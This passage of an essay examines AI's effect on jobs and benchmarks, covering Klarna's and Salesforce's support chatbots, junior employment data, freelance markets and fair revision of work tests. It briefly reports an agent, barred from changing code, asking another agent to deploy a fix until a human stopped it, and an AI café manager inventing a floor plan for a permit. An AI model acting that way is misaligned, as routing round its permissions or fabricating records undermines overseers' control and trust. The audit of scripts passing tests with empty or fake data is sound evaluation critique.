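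paddo checked the records of his own projects and found 51 cases in which a different company's or a second AI model had reviewed a change after Claude had passed it. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug. One developer's projects are a small sample, and people may choose their riskiest changes for a second opinion. But 57 percent is far more than one would expect if Claude's review had caught nearly everything. Separate information helps when a reviewer misses a fault because it has absorbed the writer's reasoning. It can't help when the fault is one that the model generally fails to recognise, and for that a different model or a person is the better check.

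Anthropic keeps people in charge of the riskiest code. Clinton writes that some entire codebases require human approval and that people review a sample of the automatic approvals, with more drawn from risky areas. In one incident, an agent was allowed to investigate faults but not to change code. Without being told to, it asked a second agent to deploy a fix, but a human reviewer stopped it.

Judging quality is harder to hand over to AI than testing. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, the AI judge was too generous about design work. In programming, the difficult judgment is often deciding what the program should do. Suppose a customer of the pump firm is entitled to discounts of 10 and 5 percent. Claude assumes that they add up to 15 percent and writes both the discount tool and its test accordingly, so the test passes. A second AI model with the same instructions may well make the same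 assumption. But if the second discount applies to the already reduced price, the correct total is 14.5 percent. To find out how the discounts combine, somebody has to ask the account manager or read the customer's contract.

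## Customer service and the employment record

Customer service is a good place to check whether employers who hand tasks to AI need fewer people, because some companies have let AI answer customers on its own since early 2024 and have published figures on the results. The AI's answers go straight to the customer, whereas a programmer can test AI's code before anyone uses it.

### Klarna's 700 agents

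Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. OpenAI reported that the chatbot had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and described this as "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. They resolved problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25 percent.

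Klarna had not dismissed 700 people. In Gizmodo's *Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People*, a spokeswoman said that Klarna's agents worked for outside contractors, which move agents to other clients when one client needs less help. Gizmodo also noted that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had not explained how the company arrived at the figure of 700.

Klarna's CEO told CBS News in an interview (*Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*) that the company had needed 3,000 contracted agents on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000". Klarna also expected to save $40 million in 2024, the difference between its budget for contractors and what it now planned to pay them.

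The figure of 700 is therefore an estimate of the labour Klarna no longer had to buy. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for more than 2,600 people. The two estimates agree only if each agent handled nearly four chats at once.

Klarna's later figures used a different unit. *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reported that the chatbot was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month in May 2025, which Siemiatkowski equated to the work of about 800 people. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that by November the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and the total saving was $60 million.

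One agent's monthly work therefore equalled about 3,300 conversations in 2024 and about 1,600 errands in 2025. The errands may have been harder, because by then the chatbot could also explain why Klarna had turned a customer down for a service. One errand may also have taken several conversations. Without Klarna's conversion formula, outsiders can't tell how much more work the chatbot was doing.

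### The return to hiring people

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Many headline writers took this to mean that the chatbot had failed.

Klarna had recruited only two agents, however, for a pilot in which people work from home at hours they choose. It hoped that such recruits would eventually replace the contractors' agents. The company called the pilot an "addition, not a rehire or reversal", according to City AM's *Klarna's AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the chatbot was getting more work. But Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that he admitted in September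 that Klarna "probably over indexed" on cutting costs with AI.

Klarna reported that the chatbot handled two thirds of chats in both 2024 and 2025, so the company had kept using it but had not extended it to most of the remaining third. The average satisfaction score can be good even if service on difficult problems is poor. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and then quickly passed him to a person. "It acts basically as a filter to get to customer support," he wrote, as quoted by Fortune (2025).

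By 2026 Klarna was using AI for easy questions, such as whether a payment had gone through, and presenting human help as a "VIP experience", according to Customer Experience Dive. Siemiatkowski still wanted to use fewer contractors and expected Klarna's own staff to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030. But CX Foundation (2026) reported that he no longer expected AI to replace human customer service completely.

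Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up 14 percent from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Over the same period, its active customers grew 8 percent and its revenue grew 27 percent. This spending category covers more than support, so Klarna may still be spending less on agents than it would have without AI.

### Contacts, problems and people

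Klarna's chatbot took two thirds of the chats, but the company needed only 23 percent fewer agents (700 of 3,000). An invented example shows how this can happen. A company gets 1,000 enquiries a week. Agents spend 4 minutes on each of the 700 simple ones and 20 minutes on each of the 300 hard ones. AI then answers all the simple enquiries and solves 600 of them. The other 100 customers ask for a person, who needs 6 minutes for each because the customer has to explain the problem again. AI has answered 70 percent of the enquiries, but the agents' work has fallen by only 25 percent, from 8,800 minutes a week to 6,600.

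| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts that AI answers | 0 | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Problems that AI solves | 0 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Minutes of human work | 8,800 | 6,600 (25% less) |

Only the last row helps to predict how many people a company needs, though a company that wants to impress investors will quote the first. Employment also depends on the number of enquiries. If that number grew by a third, the company would need as many agents as before.

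The middle row is the hardest to measure. Klarna used the fall in repeat enquiries as evidence that its chatbot solved problems, but repeat enquiries also fall when customers give up. Salesforce, which sells business software, said that its own support chatbot sometimes treated mentions of "live chat", one of the company's products, as requests to speak to a person when it was first introduced.

Salesforce made a much deeper cut than Klarna. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads", according to CX Today's *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reported that AI had handled about 1.5 million conversations and people about as many, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

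AI took half the conversations at Salesforce and the support staff fell by 44 percent, so the two figures were much closer than at Klarna. Salesforce's AI may have taken on harder questions than Klarna's, or the company may have wanted a smaller department anyway. Salesforce also kept hundreds of the 4,000 by moving them to sales and other work. CX Today added that ServiceNow, a rival that also uses AI agents, had kept its headcount steady. Salesforce sells the AI it used, so it has a reason to credit the software with as much of the reduction as possible.

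Stories like these also change as people retell them. A later Salesforce article said Klarna had replaced 700 employees in 2023 and rehired people less than a year later. In fact, the chatbot came out in 2024, the figure of 700 was a calculation about contractors' staff, and the two new agents started more than a year after the chatbot's release.

### AI that helps support agents

The best-known study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), is about augmentation. It covers about 5,000 support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave them an AI assistant that read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

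Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained about twice as much, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost a little quality. The researchers think this happened because the assistant had learned from past chats what the best agents do and passed this on to the others.

With a 15 percent productivity gain, a company can solve 15 percent more problems with the same staff, or the same number of problems with 13 percent fewer agents (1 − 1/1.15). The study measured output per agent, so it doesn't show which option employers will choose. The choice matters more as the gains grow. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, advisers used to go through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now type a request, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). If every case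 takes 64 percent less time, one adviser can do the work of nearly three.

Unlike Hinton, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, believes that companies buy more call-centre work as it gets cheaper, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. He uses it to explain why call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million (Nusca, 2026, *The relationship between AI and customer service call centers might surprise you*).

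These figures are good evidence that AI had not eliminated the world's call-centre jobs by 2025, but they are weak support for the Jevons paradox. For most of the ten years, chatbots were not yet useful for this work. Companies in rich countries have also been moving support jobs to the Philippines for decades to save on wages, so employment there can grow while it shrinks elsewhere.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

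Figures from individual companies can't show whether fewer people are working overall, because agents who leave one employer may join another. The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for one in six American workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) used ADP's records to follow 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the researchers could identify.

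The researchers used the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues to sort more than 730 occupations into five groups. They then calculated how fast employment in each group had changed since November 2022.

| Workers | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% a year | +1.1% a year |
| Aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% a year | −3.8% a year |

At these rates, the number of young workers fell by about 12 percent over the whole period in the most exposed occupations and rose by 7 percent in the least exposed. Employment fell sharply among both young software developers and young customer service workers. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks among older workers and eventually disappears.

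The June 2026 update added a comparison of occupations by type of use, based on Anthropic's division of Claude conversations into delegation and collaboration. Employment of young workers had fallen or grown more slowly in occupations where delegation was more common. The share of collaborative use had no clear relationship with employment.

This would be expected if AI replaces people when it does the whole task but not when it helps them do it. But Anthropic published the usage data in March 2026, after most of the fall had happened, so the causation could also run the other way. A department that has stopped hiring juniors may delegate more to Claude because it has nobody else to do the work. Delegation in these data is also not automation in the strict sense.

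The main rival explanations are that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made expansion more expensive, and that technology companies began to cut back that year after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Both changes hit software jobs hard, and those jobs are also highly exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose 2025 study the Stanford project extends, found the same pattern after allowing for interest rates and after leaving out the technology industry. That makes both explanations less likely, though banks and shops may also have hired too many programmers.

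Remote work could also explain the decline in junior hiring, because jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with, and juniors are harder to train remotely. The researchers allowed for this too, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work accounts for the whole decline.

A sharper test compares firms that use AI with firms that don't. If AI is the cause, junior jobs should fall mainly at the firms that use it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found this pattern in American data. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no greater at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. Encouragement is a rough measure of use, since people often use chatbots without it, but the Danish result is hard to explain if AI is the main cause.

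Even if AI caused the whole decline, the effect on total employment would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the Stanford sample. If employment had fallen 12 percent among all of them, not only those in exposed occupations, total employment in the sample would be less than 1 percent lower. That may be why the Budget Lab at Yale found little connection between exposure and employment across the whole American labour market.

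### AI agents and job advertisements

The exposure scores that Stanford used predate AI agents. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of agents on hiring. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to more than 400 AI models and processes about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They counted a response as agent use if it ended with the model calling a tool, such as one that runs code or searches a database. Agents' share of use grew from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later.

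Few firms publish how much they use agents, so the researchers relied on share prices. For each listed firm, they took 26 weeks of returns and fitted:

firm's return = a + b × growth in agent use + c × market's return + error

If *b* is high, the firm's shares tend to rise in weeks when agent use grows fast. The researchers treat *b* as investors' estimate of how much agents matter to the firm. They then used 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 firms to check whether *b* predicted how many jobs each firm advertised afterwards.

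Their clearest result concerns Claude Code 2.0, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025. They measured *b* just before the release and compared advertisements before and after. Over the next six months, firms with a *b* one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between firms) had 4.73 percent lower growth in advertisements. The fall was in non-senior jobs. Senior jobs showed no significant change, and advertised wages did not fall.

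Share prices reflect everything investors know about a firm, so a high *b* could mark companies that were about to hire less for other reasons. But Borri and colleagues found no link between *b* and job advertisements before the release, and firms with a high *b* were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official reports. Still, anything else that affected the same firms from October 2025 would produce the same pattern. In their wider analysis, the link was also strongest in health care, which is odd because one would not expect coding agents to replace people there first.

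A drop in job advertisements leads to a much smaller percentage drop in jobs. Suppose a firm with 10,000 employees loses 20 percent of them a year and advertises 2,000 jobs to replace them. If it advertises 4.7 percent fewer jobs, it ends the year with 94 fewer people, or about 1 percent of its staff.

The two studies use very different data, and both find that the decline is concentrated among junior workers, so it is less likely that a flaw in either method produced the result. Junior employment could fall even though new agents gained the most from AI in *Generative AI at Work*, because a company can manage with fewer new agents if they become productive sooner. AI may also do the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn.

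### Layoffs and unemployment

Layoffs are easier to count than jobs that companies never advertised. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

The count could be wrong in either direction. Some of these layoffs probably had other causes, since a chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 would rather tell investors about AI than admit the mistake. But the count also leaves out people who were never hired and workers who left and were not replaced. Klarna's own staff fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 two years later, according to Banking Dive, mostly because it did not replace people who left. A count of layoffs would not include those people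 or the contractors' agents.

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Amodei forecast that unemployment would reach 10 to 20 percent before May 2030. The 4.0 percent rate shows that AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work, but a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and took a job in a restaurant counts as employed.

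If AI were already replacing a lot of labour, the economy should also produce more with the same workers and equipment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks this as one of 12 indicators of an economy transformed by AI. As of May 2026, productivity growth remained at its recent level, and seven of the 12 showed no evidence of a transformation.

### Freelance work

Freelance markets should react faster than payrolls, since a client can stop buying a service without dismissing anyone. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an early study of 1.4 million job listings on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. The study found that after ChatGPT came out, demand for work that seemed easy to automate, such as some kinds of writing and coding, fell by 21 percent compared with demand for manual work.

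The comparison with manual work controls for a general decline in freelancing after the pandemic, but not for a decline that affected only technology. The study also ended before AI could do much beyond writing short texts and simple code.

Upwork, the marketplace that supplied most of the Remote Labor Index's projects, found that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related skills, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* reported that freelancers who do AI-related work earn over 40 percent more per hour on average. People who build AI systems were probably well paid before, so this doesn't show that learning to use AI raises a freelancer's pay by 40 percent. Upwork also has a reason to be optimistic about freelance work, because it earns its money from it.

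AI may change who gets the work as well as how much there is. UCLA Anderson Review described a study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. The researchers concluded that clients now treat freelancers as more interchangeable, because AI helps less experienced people produce work closer to that of experts. Highly skilled freelancers can then lose part of their advantage even if the number of projects stays the same, and a count of jobs would not measure that loss.

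### Why jobs can change later than AI, or sooner

Employment can lag years behind what AI can do, even at a company eager to use it. Suppose AI could suddenly do half the work at a company where a fifth of the staff leave each year. If the company stops hiring but dismisses nobody, it takes about three years to halve its workforce (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Klarna's staff shrank at almost this rate, by 21 percent a year. Most companies would take longer, because they first have to connect AI to their systems, test it and wait for existing contracts to end.

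Meanwhile, the work changes. At Klarna, people moved to the harder conversations. Companies may also use the time they save to answer customers they used to keep waiting, which would improve service without changing employment.

Employment can also fall before anyone has shown that AI can do the work, because managers hire for the work they expect to need done. A manager who expects AI to handle routine enquiries next year has little reason to train a new agent now. Klarna stopped recruiting in October 2023, according to CBS News, about four months before it announced what its chatbot could do. Siemiatkowski later told Kantrowitz that he tends to predict that things will happen in three months when they will probably take three years.

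Investors can add to the pressure. Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna explains* reported that shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, fell to their lowest level in seven years after Klarna's announcement. They fell because of one client's results from one month. A chief executive who sees such a fall has a reason to announce savings from AI early, and perhaps to cut staff to match.

The fall in junior hiring may partly reflect what employers expect from AI rather than what it already does. Junior jobs are the easiest to cut on that expectation, because not hiring a beginner costs nothing at first, requires no severance pay, and can be reversed by advertising the job again if AI can't do the work. But if employers are wrong, they will be short of experienced staff later. They can hire new beginners within months, but training them will take years.

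## Which test should count, and whether changing it was fair

Employers who stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work are relying on one reading of mixed results. GPT-5.5 won or tied 85 percent of its GDPval comparisons with professionals. But the best AI completed only 21 percent of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and Epoch AI's researchers would have accepted none of the AI's work on their 11 tasks. People can support almost any view of AI by choosing a test that suits it, and optimists and sceptics accuse each other of changing tests after seeing the scores.

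### Do sceptics keep raising the standard?

The oldest complaint is that sceptics raise the standard whenever AI meets it. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that researchers "redefined the boundary" between machines and people after AI mastered chess, Go and conversation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, told him that the first large language models were already general: "We got AGI when we started to have language."

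In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) applies the complaint to work. People could once reasonably assume that AI couldn't do a task until someone proved otherwise, but "we are well past the point where that null hypothesis should shift". If AI still can't do a task, theahura argues, developers can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

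Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is a much-quoted example. In October 2025 he said AI would need at least a decade to automate entire jobs "like an employee or intern" (The Information, 2025). Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls this a complete reversal. He adds that more computing power, data and reinforcement learning had been enough, without visible progress on what sceptics said agents lacked, such as the ability to keep learning after training.

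Sceptics who thought agents would be useless without such learning were wrong, at least about programming. Karpathy underestimated how soon agents would be useful, but he did not raise the standard. His two statements answer different questions, because AI can transform programmers' work before an employer can hire it like an intern. The evidence is still divided on whether AI meets that original standard. Latent Space's testers thought GPT-6 Astra could do a junior AI engineer's job, while Epoch AI would have sent back all its work.

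### Patel's defence of moving the goalposts

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, raised his standard and explained why. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) accepts that the complaint about sceptics is often fair, but argues that "some amount of goal post shifting is justified". If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he writes, "I would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work." AI has since learned to reason and to pick up new tasks from a few examples, and he had expected such abilities to be enough for that, but they were not. He concludes that "there's more to intelligence and labor than I previously realized".

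People tested those abilities instead of work itself because they were easier to test, and assumed that anything with them could also do the job. That assumption can fail, and exams rely on it too. A person who can answer hard chemistry questions has usually also spent years in a laboratory, but an AI model can learn to answer them without learning to do laboratory work.

GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, shows the problem. People often call its questions PhD-level, which suggests that a model with a high score can do a scientist's work. Greg Burnham made a much narrower claim in an Epoch AI podcast, saying he was fairly sure that high scores carry over to similar questions. By his account, models had mastered the test by the winter of 2025, about two years after it came out. Replacing it with tests of whole projects was fair, because people wanted to know whether AI could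 do knowledge work, not just answer questions.

Patel uses a dinner conversation to illustrate what such tests miss. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel agrees, but points out that the next laboratory may prepare its slides differently, and that every job contains many such small tasks. People are valuable because they can learn these tasks from a few remarks, without a separate training programme for each.

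This is also the best reply to theahura's plan to record people at work. Recording is worthwhile for a task that thousands of firms share, but it could easily cost more than it saves for a task that only one laboratory does.

### Have developers lowered the standard?

Others accuse AI companies of moving the standard in the opposite direction. Siegler (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that "AGI" had become a marketing term. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that companies talk about helping workers because "it sounds better than admitting that they plan to automate almost all work". His example is a May 2026 post in which Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them".

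Altman's post does not really lower OpenAI's standard. He was describing what the company wants its products to do, while its charter describes what AGI would be able to do. A company could build AI that outperforms people and still sell it as a tool for them. OpenAI also used the charter's definition again four months later, when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

A clearer case is the promise that 2025 would be "the year of agents". The Information reported that executives at OpenAI, Salesforce and other companies had made this promise, which made it seem that autonomous AI would soon take over people's jobs. Later that year, technology leaders were telling companies to expect less. Fortune (2025) described an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built to watch an inbox for project proposals. The agent cut the time to review projects from 20 days to two, but a person still had to check its output.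 This was a clear success for augmentation, but it didn't fulfil the promise of autonomous AI.

Companies can also lower the standard by choosing which scores to publish. Suppose a company runs 20 tests on a new model that is no better than its last one. The new model will still score higher on about ten of them by chance, and the company can publish only those ten.

Helping people can also be a goal in its own right. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that too much AI research aims at replacing people and too little at making them more capable. Tadepalli objects that this distinction is little help in predicting employment, because automation can also create jobs if demand grows enough. But an employer deciding whether to let AI work unchecked still needs to know whether it can do the task alone or only help.

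### A rule for fair revisions

Three questions separate most fair revisions from evasive ones:

1. Did someone state the new test before anyone knew the result?
2. Does the new test follow from the original claim?
3. Could AI pass it, and could AI also fail it?

The first question stops people from choosing a test to suit the scores, and the second stops them from changing the subject. The third rules out tests with only one possible outcome. If AGI is a "spiritual concept", as Brockman called it, no result could show that a model falls short.

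Patel's revised test is fairly good. He now defines AGI as, for example, AI that can completely automate 95 percent of knowledge work jobs. He adopted this test after AI had passed his earlier ones, but before it had passed this one. The test follows from the original claim, which was about work, and AI could either pass or fail it. But it is much stricter than a claim about "most" knowledge work.

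His other test, revenue, is weaker because AI may do the same work for far less than people are paid. Patel argues that if AI were as capable as knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, companies would spend trillions on it. But Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which AI completed METR's software tasks for about 3 percent of what people would cost. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year and AI does half their work at that price, AI companies receive $450 billion (0.5 × 0.03 × $30 trillion). Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030 and would conclude that AGI had not arrived, but on these assumptions AI could by then be doing half of all knowledge work. Lower prices would probably lead people to buy more, which would raise AI companies' revenue.

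Patel also predicts that in 2030 he will say "We also need X, Y, and Z thing". If he waits until then to decide what X, Y and Z are, he will fail the first question.

The change from autonomous agents to supervised ones fails the first two questions if companies present it as keeping their promise. They lowered expectations after seeing the results, and good work under supervision does not show that agents can work alone. The new test is also very easy to pass, since almost any useful software helps somebody. A company could fairly say that its agents still need checking, since that would correct a mistake.

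### What a work benchmark should record

People often disagree about whether a new requirement follows from the original claim. Hua and colleagues offer a way to settle this. They propose that every benchmark of knowledge work publish a record with four fields, shown here for the APEX-SWE task of uploading a list of users:

| Field | What it records | In this task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work | Following a procedure and keeping records |
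| Tested setting | Materials, tools, role and starting point | The list, login details and a simulated storage service |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script and an uploaded file that matches the list |
| Evaluated result | What the score checks | The script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place |

The last two fields don't match. Hua and colleagues confirmed this by altering the correct script in three ways. One version uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. One extra check caught all three, and the correct script still passed.

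They call such an omission an evaluation gap, because the task included the requirement but nobody checked it. Failing to check a requirement stated in the benchmark's general claims would also be an evaluation gap. If critics only infer a requirement from how such work is usually done, its absence is a scope boundary. The score is then still valid for what the benchmark claims to measure, but it doesn't support any broader conclusion.

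One GDPval task has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. The AI has to design a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. In a real office, somebody would sign off and file each assessment. The task doesn't mention these steps, so their absence is a scope boundary. The task does require the tool to work for all types of applicant, but OpenAI's public marking scheme doesn't check this, which is an evaluation gap.

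By this standard, adding the missing check to APEX-SWE would be fair even after an AI had passed the old version, because the task included the requirement from the start. Marking GDPval deliverables down for a missing signature, however, would change what the test measures.

Hua and colleagues then checked whether the tests for each of the 25 public tasks of this type in APEX-SWE compared the output with the data it was supposed to come from. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything that depended on the source. In the other 13, wrong data could pass, because the tests checked only some of it (ten tasks) or none of it (three). Two of the researchers judged the tasks separately and agreed on 21, then settled the other four.

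Most of the gaps were in tasks that produce many records, such as lists and reports. One task is to create an archive of customer support tickets. A script can pass all 14 tests by uploading a table with headings but no tickets, without ever opening the ticket system.

The researchers ran altered scripts for only two of the tasks and judged the other 11 from the test code. They also didn't examine whether any AI model had submitted wrong data. Their audit shows that a pass on these tasks is weak evidence of correct work, but it doesn't show whether the published scores are too high, or by how much.

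### Which work should a test sample?

Even a test that checks everything it should can cover the wrong work. GDPval selects occupations by total wages from the largest sectors of the American economy. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general test on shares of GDP or on O*NET. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) The three expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models are worth their price.

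The GDPx test covers 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, biology, law and software engineering. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 percent, and almost every model scores zero in finance and law.

Kan and colleagues wanted hard tasks, and give as an example ones that today's models solve less than 20 percent of the time. Low scores are therefore partly a result of how they chose the tasks, and a score of 12 percent does not mean that AI can do 12 percent of the work in these fields. Safety filters also reduce some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the work of making AI behave as intended).

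In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) select work that people want to hand over to AI. They object that tests based on economic value tell "a replacement story". They started from a survey of more than 1,500 workers, who rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. They kept 35 occupations where that wish was strong and total wages were high, and wrote 130 tasks.

In one GDPval task for technical sales representatives, the AI has to revise a price quote using lists of prices and freight charges. In the *JobBench* task for the same occupation, it has to assemble a whole bid from the customer's request, a site survey, internal prices, a product catalogue and a competitor's quote, which is closer to what the pump firm's account manager does. The best model in the *JobBench* study, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 45.9 percent of the available credit, but the study predates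 today's leading models.

An invented economy shows how much the choice of work can matter:

| Kind of work | Share of wages | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine administration, which workers want to hand over | 50% | 80% |
| Advising clients | 30% | 60% |
| Chip design and trading | 20% | 10% |

The same AI scores 60 percent on a test that weights work by wages, 10 percent on a test of only the most specialised fields, and 80 percent on a test of only the work people want to hand over.

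GDPval's way of choosing occupations best fits a claim about most knowledge work. A test that leaves out insurance and government can't show whether AI can do most knowledge work, though it may be a better guide to where AI companies will earn money. But Kan and colleagues are right that GDPval's tasks are dated. OpenAI wrote them before agents were common, and the tasks supply context that a good agent should now find for itself. The fairest successor would keep the broad sample of occupations and replace the tasks.

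### How soon the remaining gaps could close

Even people who agree on the test disagree about how soon AI will pass it. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, groups well-known commentators by when they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably. It puts Amodei, Altman and Suleyman among those who expect this within five to ten years, which is later than Amodei's and Suleyman's own predictions. It puts the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among those who expect it to take more than ten years.

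Those who expect rapid progress point out that general training has already removed obstacles that looked fundamental. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who wrote in March 2026 that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". Wiblin thinks AI could plausibly automate AI research fully in 2028, but that it could also take until the mid-2030s.

Whether AI can automate most knowledge work depends largely on whether training it on tasks that software can check also improves its work on tasks that software can't. Wiblin says nobody outside the AI companies knows how large this effect is. A café in Stockholm offers some evidence. The company Andon Labs put an AI called Mona in charge of it. Mona arranged electricity and broadband and managed two baristas, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to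 cook them. After two months the café had sold about $10,400 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people fail too, so Wiblin calls this a partial success. He would take a profit as strong evidence that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change even if models keep improving. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider transformative but still "normal." In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides this kind of change into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, some people adopt those products early, and others then adapt how they live and work. A test of a model covers only the first stage, so it doesn't show whether a product built on the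 model will be useful.

Reliability is a large part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. They are among the co-authors of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). The study measured reliability separately from average success and found that reliability had improved much less. Larger models were generally more robust and better at estimating their own chances of success, but were often less consistent from one attempt to the next.

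Even accurate estimates may not tell a manager which quotes to check. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 quotes right and gives every quote a 70 percent chance of being correct. Its estimates are accurate on average, but the manager still has to check all 100.

Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about adoption. He writes that "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities". He argues that skilled immigrants start work in a new country almost at once, and that an AI that learned like a person could read all of a company's messages in minutes. His argument is strong for work that any competent newcomer is allowed to do, but weaker where rules require a human, as they do for the final reading of an American patient's scan, because improving the model does not change the rule.

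The two main views lead to different expectations:

| Question | If general agents soon close the gaps | If adoption and reliability set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Does reliability improve with ability? | Yes, largely as a result of the same training | Only slowly, unless developers work on it separately |
| What follows a much better model? | Employers soon hand over whole jobs | Companies spend years building products and reorganising work |
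| When do gains appear? | Mostly when new models come out | Gradually, as people learn to use the models they have |

The evidence on the last row is divided. Demirer and colleagues credited programmers' gains mainly to better models, while He and colleagues credited practice. A clearer test would follow companies that keep the same model for a year. If their gains keep growing, adoption matters, but if the gains stop early, the model is limiting them.

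In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. It is fair to make this exception because he named it in advance. But he would also need to say how fast the change must be to count as a discontinuity. Otherwise, any rapid automation could be treated as the exception instead of as evidence against his framework.

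The two sides could also bet. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one person put the chance of AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" by 2027 at 25 percent. A reader replied that employment in these fields should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered to pay the forecaster $3,000 if it was, in return for $1,000 if it was not. At a 25 percent chance, the bet favors neither side (0.25 × $3,000 = 0.75 × $1,000). But the reader had replaced a claim about ability with one about employment. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, the forecaster could be right about what AI can do and still lose $1,000.
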